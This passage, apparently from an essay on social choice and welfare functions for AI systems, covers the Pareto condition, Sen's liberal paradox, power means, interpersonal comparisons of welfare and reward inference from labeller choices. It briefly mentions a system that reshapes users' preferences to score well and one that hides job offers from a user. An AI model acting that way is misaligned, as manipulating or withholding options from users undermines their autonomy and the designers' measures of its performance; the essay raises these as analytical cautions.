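Even without that claim, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If Ana and Ben are cautious about gambles in welfare, adding up their utilities favours whichever of them is worse off. So when a system learns utilities from people's choices between gambles, their attitudes to risk determine how it weighs inequality, even though nobody chose that weighting directly.

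### Sen's conflict between efficiency and liberty

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen argued that the Pareto condition can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. His example concerns a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude's first choice is that nobody reads the book, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man's first choice is that the prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

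Suppose the prude and the lewd man may each decide whether he himself reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. The lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto condition the prude reading it is better than the lewd man reading it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than another, and no choice satisfies all the requirements. Sen proved that no general rule can avoid this conflict if it must accept any preferences, respect unanimous ones, and let at least two people each decide one personal matter.

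The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people can waive their rights, so the two men could agree that only the prude will read the book. Such a deal is hard to enforce without watching what people read, and someone may value a right without wanting to trade it. Robert Nozick argued instead that rights should limit the options before society ranks them. An AI system that followed this approach would exclude policies that override people's personal choices and compute the frontier from the rest. The lewd man would then read the book, even though both men would prefer that the prude read it. Whether that is a defect depends on whether preferences about what another person reads should count.

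### Preferences that are a poor guide to welfare

If Ana and Ben both prefer a useless treatment because they believe the same false claim about it, the Pareto condition for preferences favours giving it to them, even though their agreement reflects only a shared mistake. The problem is harder when people agree because they hold different beliefs.

People can also adapt their preferences to having little. Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. If Ben has learned not to want help, a system that measures his welfare by his requests will record no loss of welfare when it neglects him.

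Hostile preferences change the calculation. In the time-sharing example, suppose Ben resents Ana's success, so that the system records his utility as b − 0.6a. The plain sum of their utilities is then 50 − 10x, and the system gives Ben the whole day, which would otherwise have gone to Ana. Resentment can also block a Pareto improvement, since splitting the idle time lowers Ben's recorded utility from −4 at (40, 20) to −5 at (50, 25). Harsanyi saw this danger and wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

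An AI system can also change the preferences its designers use to judge it. Suppose users would reject a news feed today but approve of it after reading it for a year. Whether the feed is a Pareto improvement then depends on when the designers measure preferences. If they count only the later preferences, a system can score well by persuading people to want what it already provides.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, and that some values may be impossible to compare on a single scale. If Ana cannot rank a career against a friendship, her ranking is incomplete and Harsanyi's first premise fails. They also argue that rational people need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

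Instead of aggregating preferences, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit each system's social role, such as general assistant, and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed to. A system could then refuse to act on Ben's resentment without first giving it a weight. But if the system has limited time, the standards must still determine how much of it Ana and Ben get. The negotiators will also look for terms that make everyone better off, so a version of the Pareto condition is likely to reappear in the negotiation.

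### The condition stated for welfare

Many of these objections arise from using preferences to measure welfare, and can be avoided by stating the condition in terms of what is good for people, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, like Greaves, do. Ana and Ben's belief in a treatment that does nothing for them then no longer counts in its favor. Splitting the idle time is an improvement again if resentment does not itself affect Ben's welfare. In Sen's example, if reading the book would distress the prude and please the lewd man, giving it to the prude makes both worse off, whatever they prefer. The conflict with liberty then disappears, although it can return if one man's welfare depends on what the other reads.

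In this form, the condition is hard to reject when outcomes are certain. A critic would have to say that a change can be bad, or at least no improvement, even if it benefits someone and harms no one. Some egalitarians say this when the benefit goes to a person who is already better off than everyone else, because the benefit increases inequality. They must then explain for whose sake that person should be denied the benefit.

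The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge what is good for people, and the judge may be wrong. Preferences are still the best evidence in many cases, particularly when people are well informed and the choice concerns their own lives. A developer can give such preferences a lot of weight as evidence and give very little to resentment or to tastes the system itself has created. But even an accurate measure of welfare does not protect freedom of choice. Suppose a system correctly predicts which job would suit Ana best and hides the other offers from her. If she ends up better off and nobody is worse off, the change is a Pareto improvement in welfare. A designer who thinks the choice should be hers has to rule out that policy separately.

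## Welfare functions and the shapes of their indifference curves

Once a designer has decided what counts as welfare and which policies to exclude, they need a welfare function to pick a point on the frontier. Common welfare functions differ mainly in how large a gain to one person must be to make up for a loss to another. The slope of a social indifference curve gives this exchange rate at each point, so the shape of the curves shows how strongly a function favours the worse off. The examples again assume that Ana's and Ben's welfare is on the same scale, and many of the results would change otherwise.

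### The sum, the product and the minimum

The indifference curves of the utilitarian sum, a + b, are straight lines of slope minus one, so a unit gained by Ana always makes up for a unit lost by Ben, even if Ben has almost nothing. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives the example of (101, 0), which has a higher sum than (50, 50).

Nash welfare is the product a × b, or its square root, the geometric mean, which ranks vectors in the same way. Its indifference curves are hyperbolas, and trade-offs along them depend on proportional changes, so doubling Ana's welfare makes up for halving Ben's. At (80, 10), Ana has eight times as much as Ben, so she must gain about 8 units for every unit he loses. The curves never reach the axes, because no amount of welfare for Ana can make up for leaving Ben with nothing. If somebody has zero welfare under every available policy, the product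 is always zero and the function cannot rank the policies.

Egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare is the welfare of the worst-off person. Its indifference curves are L-shaped, with the corner at equality, so (80, 10) is as good as (10, 10). While Ben is worse off than Ana, no gain for her makes up for any loss to him. Some Pareto improvements also leave the minimum unchanged. If Ana's tasks run out after 20% of the day, her welfare is at most 20. Moving from (20, 20), where the system is idle for 40% of the day, to (20, 40), where it works all day, then helps Ben but leaves the minimum at 20.

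A refinement called leximin breaks such ties. It compares the worst-off people in two vectors, then the second worst-off if the worst-off have equal welfare, and so on. It picks (20, 40) and never picks an inefficient point. But leximin has no indifference curves in the usual sense, since the only other vector as good as (80, 10) is (10, 80). No formula that gives each vector a single number can reproduce leximin's ranking, so strictly speaking it isn't a welfare function.

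### The power mean

One formula links the sum, the product and the minimum. For n people with welfare u₁ to uₙ, the power mean is

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the average, which ranks vectors the same way as the sum when the number of people is fixed. It is undefined at p = 0, but its values approach the geometric mean as p approaches zero and the minimum as p approaches negative infinity. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses this family to judge voting rules and extends it to the limit where p approaches infinity and only the best-off person counts. That case largely represents unfairness, and the paper includes it mainly because it belongs to the same family.

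For small changes, Ana must gain (a/b)^(1−p) units to offset each unit Ben loses. On the frontier of the time-sharing example, a + 2b = 100, she loses 2 units for every unit he gains, so the best split is where (a/b)^(1−p) equals 2. At p = 0.5, the square root of a/b must be 2, so Ana has four times as much welfare as Ben, and the frontier equation gives (66.7, 16.7). At p = −1, the square of a/b must be 2, so she has about 1.41 times as much. At p = 1, she always needs only 1 unit to offset each unit he loses, but the frontier gives her 2, so she gets the whole day.

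| Welfare function | p | Gain for Ana that offsets each unit Ben loses, at (80, 10) | Best point on the time-sharing frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | (100, 0) |
| Power mean | 0.5 | 2.8 | (66.7, 16.7) |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 8 | (50, 25) |
| Power mean | −1 | 64 | (41.4, 29.3) |
| Minimum | −∞ | no gain is enough | (33.3, 33.3) |

The sign of p also determines how low one person's welfare can go along an indifference curve. If p is between 0 and 1, the curves reach the axes. At p = 0.5, (80, 10) is as good as (146.6, 0), so a large enough gain for Ana can make up for leaving Ben with nothing. If p is negative, each person's welfare stays above a positive minimum on each curve. On the curve through (80, 10) for p = −1, that minimum is about 8.9 for both people, however much the other has.

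On this frontier the best point moves smoothly as p changes, but it can jump if the system has only a few policies to choose from. Suppose it can produce only (80, 10) or (40, 20). Both have a product of 800, so they tie at p = 0. If p is slightly above zero, the system picks (80, 10). If p is slightly below zero, it picks (40, 20), which halves Ana's welfare and doubles Ben's. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in p can sometimes lead to dramatically different policies. The paper also uses the fact that a vector's power mean never falls as p rises. For example, (80, 10) scores 10 by the minimum, 28.3 by the geometric mean and 45 by the average, so a higher score from a different p doesn't indicate a better policy.

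### Weights that depend on rank

The generalised Gini function favours the worse off by weighting people's welfare by rank. It sorts their welfare from lowest to highest, multiplies each number by the weight for its rank, and adds the results. Siddique and colleagues use it to train systems that serve several users. They require the weights to be positive, to add up to one and to decrease strictly from the worst-off person to the best-off.

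With two people, the function is ω times the lower welfare plus 1 − ω times the higher, where ω is between one half and one. Each indifference curve has two straight pieces that meet in a kink where both people have equal welfare. While Ana is better off than Ben, she must gain ω/(1 − ω) units to offset each unit he loses. If ω is 0.6, the rate is 1.5, whether she has slightly more than Ben or ten times as much.

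In the time-sharing example, an extra hundredth of the day for Ana raises her welfare by 1 and lowers Ben's by 0.5. While Ana is better off than Ben, this changes the score by (1 − ω) − 0.5ω, or 1 − 1.5ω. If ω is below 2/3, the change is positive and the system gives Ana the whole day. If ω is above 2/3, the system gives Ben more time until their welfare is equal at (33.3, 33.3). It stops there because any more time would make Ben better off than Ana, and his weight would drop to 1 − ω.

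The best point therefore jumps from (100, 0) to equality as ω rises past 2/3. Equality scores 33.3 whatever ω is, while (100, 0) scores 34 at ω = 0.66 and 33 at ω = 0.67. When ω is exactly 2/3, all splits of the full day that leave Ana at least as well off as Ben tie. No choice of ω makes (50, 25) the only best point, although it maximizes Nash welfare.

The jump occurs because both the frontier and the pieces of the curve are straight. If the system's help has diminishing returns, so that Ana's welfare is 100√x and Ben's is 50√(1−x), the frontier bulges outwards. With a weight of 0.6, the chosen point is then (80, 30), and it moves gradually as ω rises.

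### Priority for the worse off

Moving 20 units from Ana to Ben changes (80, 10) to (60, 30). The total is still 90, but the gap is smaller. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, counts this as an improvement. In the version in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026), if two vectors differ only in the welfare of two people, the total is the same in both, and the same person is ahead in both, the vector with the smaller gap is better.

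The distributions (80, 10) and (60, 30) have the same sum, so the sum satisfies only a weaker principle, that such a transfer never makes things worse. The minimum also satisfies only the weaker principle, because a transfer between two people who are both better off than a third does not change it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) accepts both as limiting cases of the power mean that reward redistribution at least weakly. Leximin, the generalised Gini function and the power means with p below 1 satisfy the strict principle, although the power means have complications when someone has zero welfare.

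The strict principle is also closely tied to prioritarianism. A prioritarian welfare function adds up g(u) over everybody, where u is a person's welfare and g is increasing and concave, meaning that each further unit of welfare adds less than the one before. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) recounts the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 result that a sum of this form satisfies the transfer principle if and only if g has both properties. The square root in Sen's objection to Harsanyi is one such g, and summing it ranks vectors exactly as the power mean with p = 0.5 does. The logarithm is another, and it gives Nash welfare.

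Designers who write their own formula to balance fairness and efficiency should test it on more than two people. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) reports that a function proposed by Hooker and Williams satisfies the transfer principle only for two people, contrary to what earlier work stated. The paper's own functions can also violate the principle, though they satisfy a weaker condition.

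The principle covers only transfers in which nothing is lost, so it does not settle most practical questions. In the time-sharing example, Ben gains one unit for every two that Ana loses, so the principle does not apply, and whether the system should give him more of the day depends on how quickly g flattens.

### Axioms that single out the power mean

Many functions besides the power mean satisfy the transfer principle. The usual argument for the power mean starts from axioms, properties that any acceptable ranking of welfare vectors should have. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recommends axioms partly because they make a designer's normative requirements explicit. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, combine these five:

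- **Monotonicity:** if everyone is better off in one vector than in another, it is better.
- **Symmetry:** it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in welfare cannot reverse a strict ranking.
- **Independence of unconcerned people:** the ranking of two vectors does not depend on the level of anyone who has the same welfare in both.
- **Independence of common scale:** multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

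The axioms other than the one about scale imply that the function adds up some quantity w(u) over everybody. (This step needs at least three people, since the independence axiom rules out little with two.) The axiom about scale then determines the form of w. Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number, such as ten, must not change the ranking, so the exchange rate between Ana and Ben must be the same at (80, 10) as at (8, 1). The rate can therefore depend only on the ratio of their welfare, which requires w to be a power or the logarithm, up to a constant factor and an added constant. The ranking must then match that of a power mean. The strict transfer principle limits p to values below 1, and the weak version also allows p = 1.

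*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) adds two axioms that turn this family of rankings into the power mean formula. Doubling everyone's welfare must double the score, and if everyone has a welfare of 1, the score must be 1. These axioms do not change any ranking, but they put the score in the same units as individual welfare, so we can say that Ben's welfare is below the group's score.

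The generalised Gini function violates the independence axiom. Suppose a third person, Carla, joins the group, and the weights from worst-off to best-off are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A change raises Ana from 10 to 12, lowers Ben from 30 to 25, and does not affect Carla. If Carla has 20, Ana is the worst off and Ben the best off, so Ana's gain adds 1 to the score, Ben's loss subtracts 5/6, and the score rises. If Carla has 0, Ana is in the middle, so her gain adds only 2/3. Ben's loss still subtracts 5/6, so the score falls.

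Prioritarians regard this as a mistake, because Carla neither gains nor loses and how badly off Ana is does not depend on Carla's level. Egalitarians who care about relative position find the result reasonable, because Ana is the worst-off person in one case and not in the other. The theorem cannot resolve this disagreement, because it assumes the prioritarian answer.

The axiom about scale is also open to dispute. Under a power mean, the exchange rate at a ratio of two to one is the same whether Ana and Ben are both close to starving or both prosperous. One could reasonably think that relative gaps matter more when people are struggling to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which is about triage and similar decisions, instead bases its welfare functions on axioms of increasing or decreasing aversion to inequality.

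### Every efficient point can maximise a product

Like the sum, the product can have a weight for each person. It then has the form a^v × b^(1−v), where v is Ana's weight and 1 − v is Ben's. People who favour aggregating welfare this way sometimes call their view geometric utilitarianism.

Weights that make an efficient point maximise a weighted sum convert easily into weights that make it maximise a weighted product. If e is the point and φᵢ is person i's weight in the sum, the new weight is

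ψᵢ = φᵢeᵢ / (φ₁e₁ + … + φₙeₙ).

Each person's weight in the product is their share of the weighted sum at e. In the quarter-circle example, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give (6, 8) a weighted sum of 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, so the product weights are 0.36 for Ana and 0.64 for Ben.

The formula works because, at e, the logarithm of the product rises at a rate of ψᵢ/eᵢ per unit of person i's welfare, and this rate is proportional to φᵢ. The curve of the product therefore has the same slope at e as the line of the weighted sum. To show that no attainable point has a higher product, suppose that everyone has positive welfare at e, and let u be any attainable vector. The weighted product at u divided by that at e is the weighted geometric mean of the ratios uᵢ/eᵢ. This is at most their arithmetic mean with the same weights, which equals the weighted sum at u divided by the weighted sum at e. Since e maximises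 the weighted sum, that quotient is at most 1, so the product at u cannot exceed the product at e.

On the straight frontier, where both people gain from every hour they receive, the weights in the product equal the shares of the day. Equal weights give (50, 25), and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give (80, 10). This removes a practical defect of the weighted sum, which can never select an even split as the only best point. But it also means the weighted product can be used to excuse almost any split. If Ana runs the system and takes 99% of the day, she can truthfully report that her policy maximises a welfare function with weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

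Every efficient point in a convex attainable set maximises some weighted sum, so the same conversion works everywhere on the frontier. (If somebody has no welfare at a point, their weight in the product is zero, and other points may tie with that point.) Showing that a policy maximises some welfare function therefore shows little more than that the policy is efficient. Justifying the policy requires reasons for the function and its weights that do not depend on which policy they select.

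### Trade-offs between separate people

Maximizing the sum of welfare means giving Ana the whole day of help and Ben none. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because they also get the benefit, but Ben gets nothing in return for going without help.

A utilitarian can reply that under every function in the table, some people lose for others' benefit. In the move from (100, 0) to (50, 25), Ana loses 50 units without compensation. Counting each unit equally also takes everyone seriously, since nobody's welfare counts for less because of who they are. This reply works against a ban on all such trade-offs, which would leave the system unable to choose between efficient points. It works less well against the narrower complaint that the sum ignores how badly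 off Ben already is, and that complaint supports a lower p.

Robert Nozick illustrated the problem with the "utility monster", a being that gets far more welfare from resources than anybody else does. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses the Cookie Monster as an example. Maximizing the sum of welfare gives him almost everything. Utilitarians usually answer that real people have diminishing returns. If Ana's welfare is 100√x and Ben's is 50√(1−x), the sum is highest at (89.4, 22.4), where Ben gets a fifth of the day even though an equal share of time does half as much for him. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a fact about people's needs and would not protect Ben from someone whose returns did not diminish.

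Moderate priority to the worse off does not always protect Ben either. If returns are constant and Ana benefits k times as much from an hour as Ben does, the power mean gives her k^(p/(1−p)) times as much of the day. With k = 1,000 and p = 0.5, she gets 99.9% of it. If p is negative, the person who benefits less from each hour gets more of the day. Ben gets about 97% at p = −1, and 99.9% if we maximize the minimum welfare. Garrabrant's counterpart to the Cookie Monster is Oscar the Grouch, who gets almost nothing out of anything and so receives nearly all the resources of an egalitarian society.

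With constant returns to time, p = 0 is the only value at which k makes no difference. Nash welfare, which maximizes the product, then gives Ana and Ben half the day each. This is an advantage when people have equal claims to the system's time. It's harder to defend when the aim is to benefit people, since Ben gets half the day even if he hardly benefits from it.

### Tiny gains for the worst off

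The case with k = 1,000 also shows what is wrong with the minimum. An even split of the day gives Ana 500 units and Ben 0.5. Maximizing the minimum instead gives each of them about 1 unit, so Ana loses 499 units and Ben gains half a unit. The principle behind this choice is Hammond Equity, which *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* presents alongside the transfer principle. Unlike the transfer principle, Hammond Equity does not require the total to stay the same. It counts any change that narrows the gap between two people without reversing their order as no worse, however much the better-off person loses.

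Heidari and colleagues give a less extreme example with five people. Model A gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The minimum ranks A higher because the worst-off person would get 2.5% less under D, even though the other four would get between 12.5% and 62.5% more. Heidari and colleagues conclude that even a risk-averse person should choose D from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which of the five people they will be.

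Defenders of Rawls point out that he proposed the minimum for the basic institutions of society and the distribution of goods such as income and opportunities, not for every decision about welfare. He also thought that well-designed institutions would rarely produce such lopsided trade-offs. That may answer the objection to Rawls, but it doesn't help an engineer who uses the minimum to allocate a system's time from day to day. It is better to replace the minimum with a rule that still gives strong priority to the worst off. The power mean ranks D above A until p falls to about −64, so a designer can choose a p of −5 or −10 without giving up large gains for most people to prevent a tiny loss to one.

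### Levelling down

A designer who objects to inequality itself might measure social welfare as the average minus the gap between Ana and Ben. Then (50, 25) scores 37.5 − 25 = 12.5 and (25, 25) scores 25. The system would halve Ana's welfare even though Ben would gain nothing. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) identifies it with the monotonicity axiom.

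Prioritarians avoid the problem. They give Ben's gains extra weight because he is badly off, but they still count a loss to Ana as a loss. Egalitarians can answer that levelling down is better in one respect, because it reduces inequality, but worse overall. The generalised Gini function makes this answer precise. For two people, it equals the average minus (ω − ½) times the gap. Because ω is less than one, lowering Ana to Ben's level always reduces the average by more than it reduces the penalty for the gap. At ω = 0.6, moving from (50, 25) to (25, 25) lowers the score from 35 to 25.

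The levelling-down objection therefore rules out large penalties for inequality but not concern for equality as such. An egalitarian who avoids large penalties and a prioritarian can both accept the Pareto condition and the transfer principle. They disagree about whether the value of one person's gain depends on how well off an unaffected person is, as in cases like Carla's.

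## Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The time-sharing example puts Ana's and Ben's welfare on the same scale, but real systems get their numbers from surveys, choices or behaviour, which don't provide a shared scale. Every scale has a zero point and a unit, which is the amount of welfare that counts as 1. If an engineer changes the zero point or the unit for Ben alone, the system may choose a different policy even though nothing in Ben's life has changed.

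### Changing one person's scale

Suppose the engineer triples Ben's numbers, so that his welfare is 150(1−x) when Ana gets a share x of the day. The sum of their welfare is then 150 − 50x, and a system that maximises it gives the whole day to Ben instead of Ana. A system that maximises the minimum moves from (33.3, 33.3) to (60, 60), where Ana gets 60% of the day. The product of their welfare triples for every split, so the Nash split still gives each of them half the day.

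Now suppose the engineer keeps Ben's original unit and adds 20 to each of his numbers. The sum rises by 20 for every split, so its best split doesn't change. The product becomes 100x(70 − 50x), which is highest when Ana gets 70% of the day. The table gives Ana's share in each case.

| Ben's welfare | Sum | Nash welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1−x) | 100% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 150(1−x) | 0% | 50% | 60% |
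| 50(1−x) + 20 | 100% | 70% | 46.7% |

Tripling Ben's welfare numbers gets him more of the system's time if the system maximises the sum of welfare, and less if it maximises the minimum. This is because the sum depends on how much he gains from an hour, while the minimum depends on how well off he already is. A user who wants more time therefore has an incentive to exaggerate his gains under the first rule and to understate his welfare under the second.

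### Which comparisons each function requires

In 1970 Amartya Sen introduced a way to describe these differences. His method lists the changes of scale that preserve the numbers' meaning, and requires that none of them change the ranking of welfare vectors. For example, if only comparisons of levels are meaningful, such as "Ana is better off than Ben", then taking the square root of everyone's numbers preserves their meaning, because the levels stay in the same order.

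| Welfare function | Changes of scale that never affect its ranking | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | the same new unit for everyone, and any constant added for each person | gains and losses |
| Minimum, leximin | any increasing change, if it is the same for everyone | levels |
| Generalised Gini | the same new unit and the same added constant for everyone | levels, gains and losses |
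| Other power means | the same new unit for everyone | levels, gains and losses, and distance from zero |
| Nash welfare | a separate new unit for each person | proportional changes, measured from each person's zero |

If we take the square roots of Ana's and Ben's welfare numbers, maximizing the minimum still gives Ana a third of the day, but maximizing the sum now gives her two-thirds instead of all of it. Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person. Adding 20 to both people's original numbers moves the Nash split from half each to 60% for Ana. A designer might set each person's zero at the welfare they would have without the system. If Ben has plenty of other help and Ana has none, that choice leaves his advantage out of the comparison.

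Other theorems derive the welfare function from the available comparisons. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, surveys such theorems for rules that work for all possible welfare numbers, favour any change that benefits everyone, rank two outcomes only by people's welfare in those two, and have no dictator. If only gains and losses are comparable, the rule must be a weighted sum, and treating people symmetrically makes the weights equal. Roberts proved in 1980 that if only levels are comparable, social welfare must follow the level of one person in each outcome. Symmetry requires choosing this person by their welfare rank, and a mild equity condition selects the worst-off.

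Being able to compare levels of welfare as well as gains and losses adds less than one might expect. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) report in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that, for three or more people, a rule that is symmetric, mildly equitable, responsive to every Pareto improvement and independent of unconcerned people must be either leximin or the sum, possibly with a way of breaking ties in the sum. Dropping the independence condition also allows the generalised Gini function, but a designer who wants to be stricter about large inequalities than small ones, or about inequality among the poor, still needs a scale with a meaningful zero or unit. Roberts gives the example of a rule that counts (8, 14) as equal to (10, 10). It must also count (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10), because changing the scale's unit and zero turns one case into another. The Gini function with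 a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off person gives all four vectors a score of 10.

Even adding up welfare requires more than ranking gains and losses by size. Suppose a change helps Ana and hurts Ben and Carla, and Ana's gain is larger than either loss. Roberts points out that the two losses together may still exceed the gain. To find out, we need another outcome, in which Ben is better off than he was before the change by exactly as much as Carla loses. The gap between Ben's welfare in that outcome and his welfare after the change equals the two losses combined, so we can compare it with Ana's gain. Roberts proves that if the rule may not use other outcomes in this way, the only option without a dictator is to add up the welfare of two people and ignore everyone else.

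### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether a rule could turn individual rankings of outcomes into a social ranking without comparing one person's welfare with another's. He set four conditions. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever people prefer. If everybody prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher. The social ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how people rank those two. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's. Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions if there are at least three outcomes. Majority voting fails the first, since one majority can prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x.

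Blackorby and Bossert state a version for welfare vectors. For two people, the argument compares (80, 10), which Ana prefers, with (50, 25), which Ben prefers. If only each person's own ranking matters, we can replace Ana's 80 with any number above 50 and Ben's 10 with any number below 25 without changing the result. The two vectors cannot tie, because (90, 15) would then also tie with (50, 25), although it is better than (80, 10) for both people. So one vector must be better. If it is (80, 10), then (50.1, 0) must also be better than (50, 25), and by the same kind of replacement Ana's preference decides every disagreement. If it is (50, 25), Ben's preference decides every disagreement.

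Sen showed that knowing the size of each person's own gains and losses does not help if we still cannot compare them between people. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 1/300 and adding 49.83 leaves 50 at about 50 and turns 80 into about 50.1, so her margin over 50 can be as small as we like. We could judge whether the margin is large by her own standards by comparing it with a third outcome, but Arrow's third condition forbids this.

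### Putting people on one scale

The simplest common scale gives each person's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1, which breaks that condition. In the time-sharing example, Ana's score is then x and Ben's is 1 − x. The sum is 1 for every split of the full day, so it no longer reflects that the system helps Ana twice as much. The method treats the difference between best and worst outcomes as equally large for everyone, which favours people for whom it is small. If a group is choosing lunch, for example, a mild dislike of mushrooms can count as much as a severe allergy to nuts.

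The scores also depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the system could leak Ben's private files, which would leave Ana with a welfare of 0 and Ben with −50. Nobody wants this option, but it doubles the range of Ben's welfare, so a full day of help now raises his score by only 0.5. Maximizing the sum of scores then means giving Ana the whole day.

Equal variance gives everyone's scores the same spread across all the outcomes, instead of the same distance between the extremes. It assumes that a typical choice matters equally to everyone, and it favours people who care about a few outcomes and are indifferent to the rest. Suppose there are ten options, Ana likes only one of them, and Ben likes five others. If scores run from 0 to 1, Ana's favourite and each of Ben's five are worth 1. Setting both variances to 1 makes hers worth 3.3 more than the options she doesn't like, and each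 of his worth 2 more, because her original scores vary less. Adding near-copies of an option to the list changes these weights.

When a system knows only people's rankings, it can give each person's worst outcome a score of 0, the next worst 1, and so on. Adding these scores across people gives the Borda rule. Roberts justifies the rule as a utilitarian's best guess when any step in a ranking is as likely as any other to be the larger difference in welfare. The guess gets worse if the list contains many trivial variations on one outcome.

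Using money avoids this dependence on the list, but counting everyone's willingness to pay equally assumes that a pound is worth as much welfare to one person as to another. This assumption favours the rich. If Ana earns ten times as much as Ben, and the value of a pound to each is inversely proportional to their income, she will pay ten times as much as he will for the same benefit.

Roberts describes a more careful version, money-metric utility, which measures a person's situation by the income that would make them equally well off in a fixed benchmark situation. If Ben is ill on £40,000 a year and would be equally well off if he were healthy on £25,000, he scores 25,000. This accounts for his illness, but it assumes that any two healthy people on £25,000 are equally well off. It disadvantages anyone who, even in good health, would need more money than others to be equally well off. A different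 benchmark could also reverse comparisons between people.

The most direct way to compare welfare is to have people rate their own lives or have observers rate them. Self-ratings are comparable only if everyone uses the scale in the same way. If they don't, a system that adds up ratings favours people who use the extremes of the scale, and one that maximises the lowest rating neglects people who have learned to call a hard life satisfactory. Researchers can look for such differences by asking everyone to rate the same descriptions of lives. Observers can correct for these differences, but they may favour people whose lives they understand.

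Giving everyone a score from 0 to 1 is a defensible way to give people an equal say, but it doesn't measure welfare. If the aim is to do people good, direct judgments of their welfare are the better starting point, together with evidence about their health, income and choices.

### Rough and conflicting comparisons

A comparison can be useful without being exact. Sen points out that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. Suppose that one unit on Ben's scale is worth k units on Ana's. Maximizing the sum gives Ana the whole day if k is below 2, and Ben if it is above 2. An engineer who is sure that k is between 1 and 1.8 therefore doesn't need a more precise estimate. If k could be anywhere between 1 and 3, the comparison does not settle the choice.

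Averaging over the possible values of k may not settle who should get the day, because the result can depend on whose unit we hold fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 4. In Ana's units, a full day is worth 100 to her and an average of 125 to Ben, so Ben should get it. In Ben's units, it is worth 50 to him and an average of 62.5 to Ana, so Ana should get it.

Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to merge several judges' comparisons of people's welfare into one. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and differences, the merged comparison must follow a single judge's. If ratios are also meaningful, the merged number must be a product of the judges' numbers, each raised to some power. For judges who put k at 1 and 4, powers of one half give 2, whichever unit we hold fixed. With k at 2, every split of the full day gives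 the same sum.

### Strength of preference in training data

Developers of language models usually have comparisons of answers, not judgments of well-being. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these choices to train the model. The Bradley-Terry model converts choices into numbers called rewards. It assumes that someone whose rewards for two answers are r₁ and r₂ chooses the second with probability

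1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁)).

If Ana chooses the second answer 73% of the time, the inferred difference in reward is 1, and if she chooses it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. The model therefore estimates how strongly she prefers an answer from how consistently she chooses it.

Adding a constant to all of Ana's rewards changes none of these probabilities, so her choices do not determine the zero point of her rewards. The unit of her rewards depends on the noise in her choices. Suppose Ana prefers answer A and Ben prefers answer B, and each would gain the same amount of welfare from getting their way. Ana reads carefully and chooses A 88% of the time. Ben is tired, which doubles the noise in his choices, and he chooses B only 73% of the time. The model infers a reward difference of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so the sum favours A even though their stakes are equal. Ben would choose B just as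 often if he read carefully but had half as much to gain.

Consistency can also mislead when both labellers are careful. Someone who rejects a spelling mistake 99% of the time has an inferred preference of 4.6. If the same person rejects a subtle error in medical advice only 60% of the time because it is hard to detect, the inferred preference is 0.4, though the medical error could do far more harm.

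Aouad and colleagues make the usual assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Treating preferences of equal inferred strength as equal in welfare is therefore an interpersonal comparison, and it gives careless people less influence because their noisier choices look like weaker preferences. A developer could estimate each labeller's carelessness from questions on which everyone has the same stake, then rescale the rewards inferred from that labeller's choices to correct for it. But someone would first have to judge that the stakes are equal, since the choices alone cannot establish this.

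### Averages from anonymous labels

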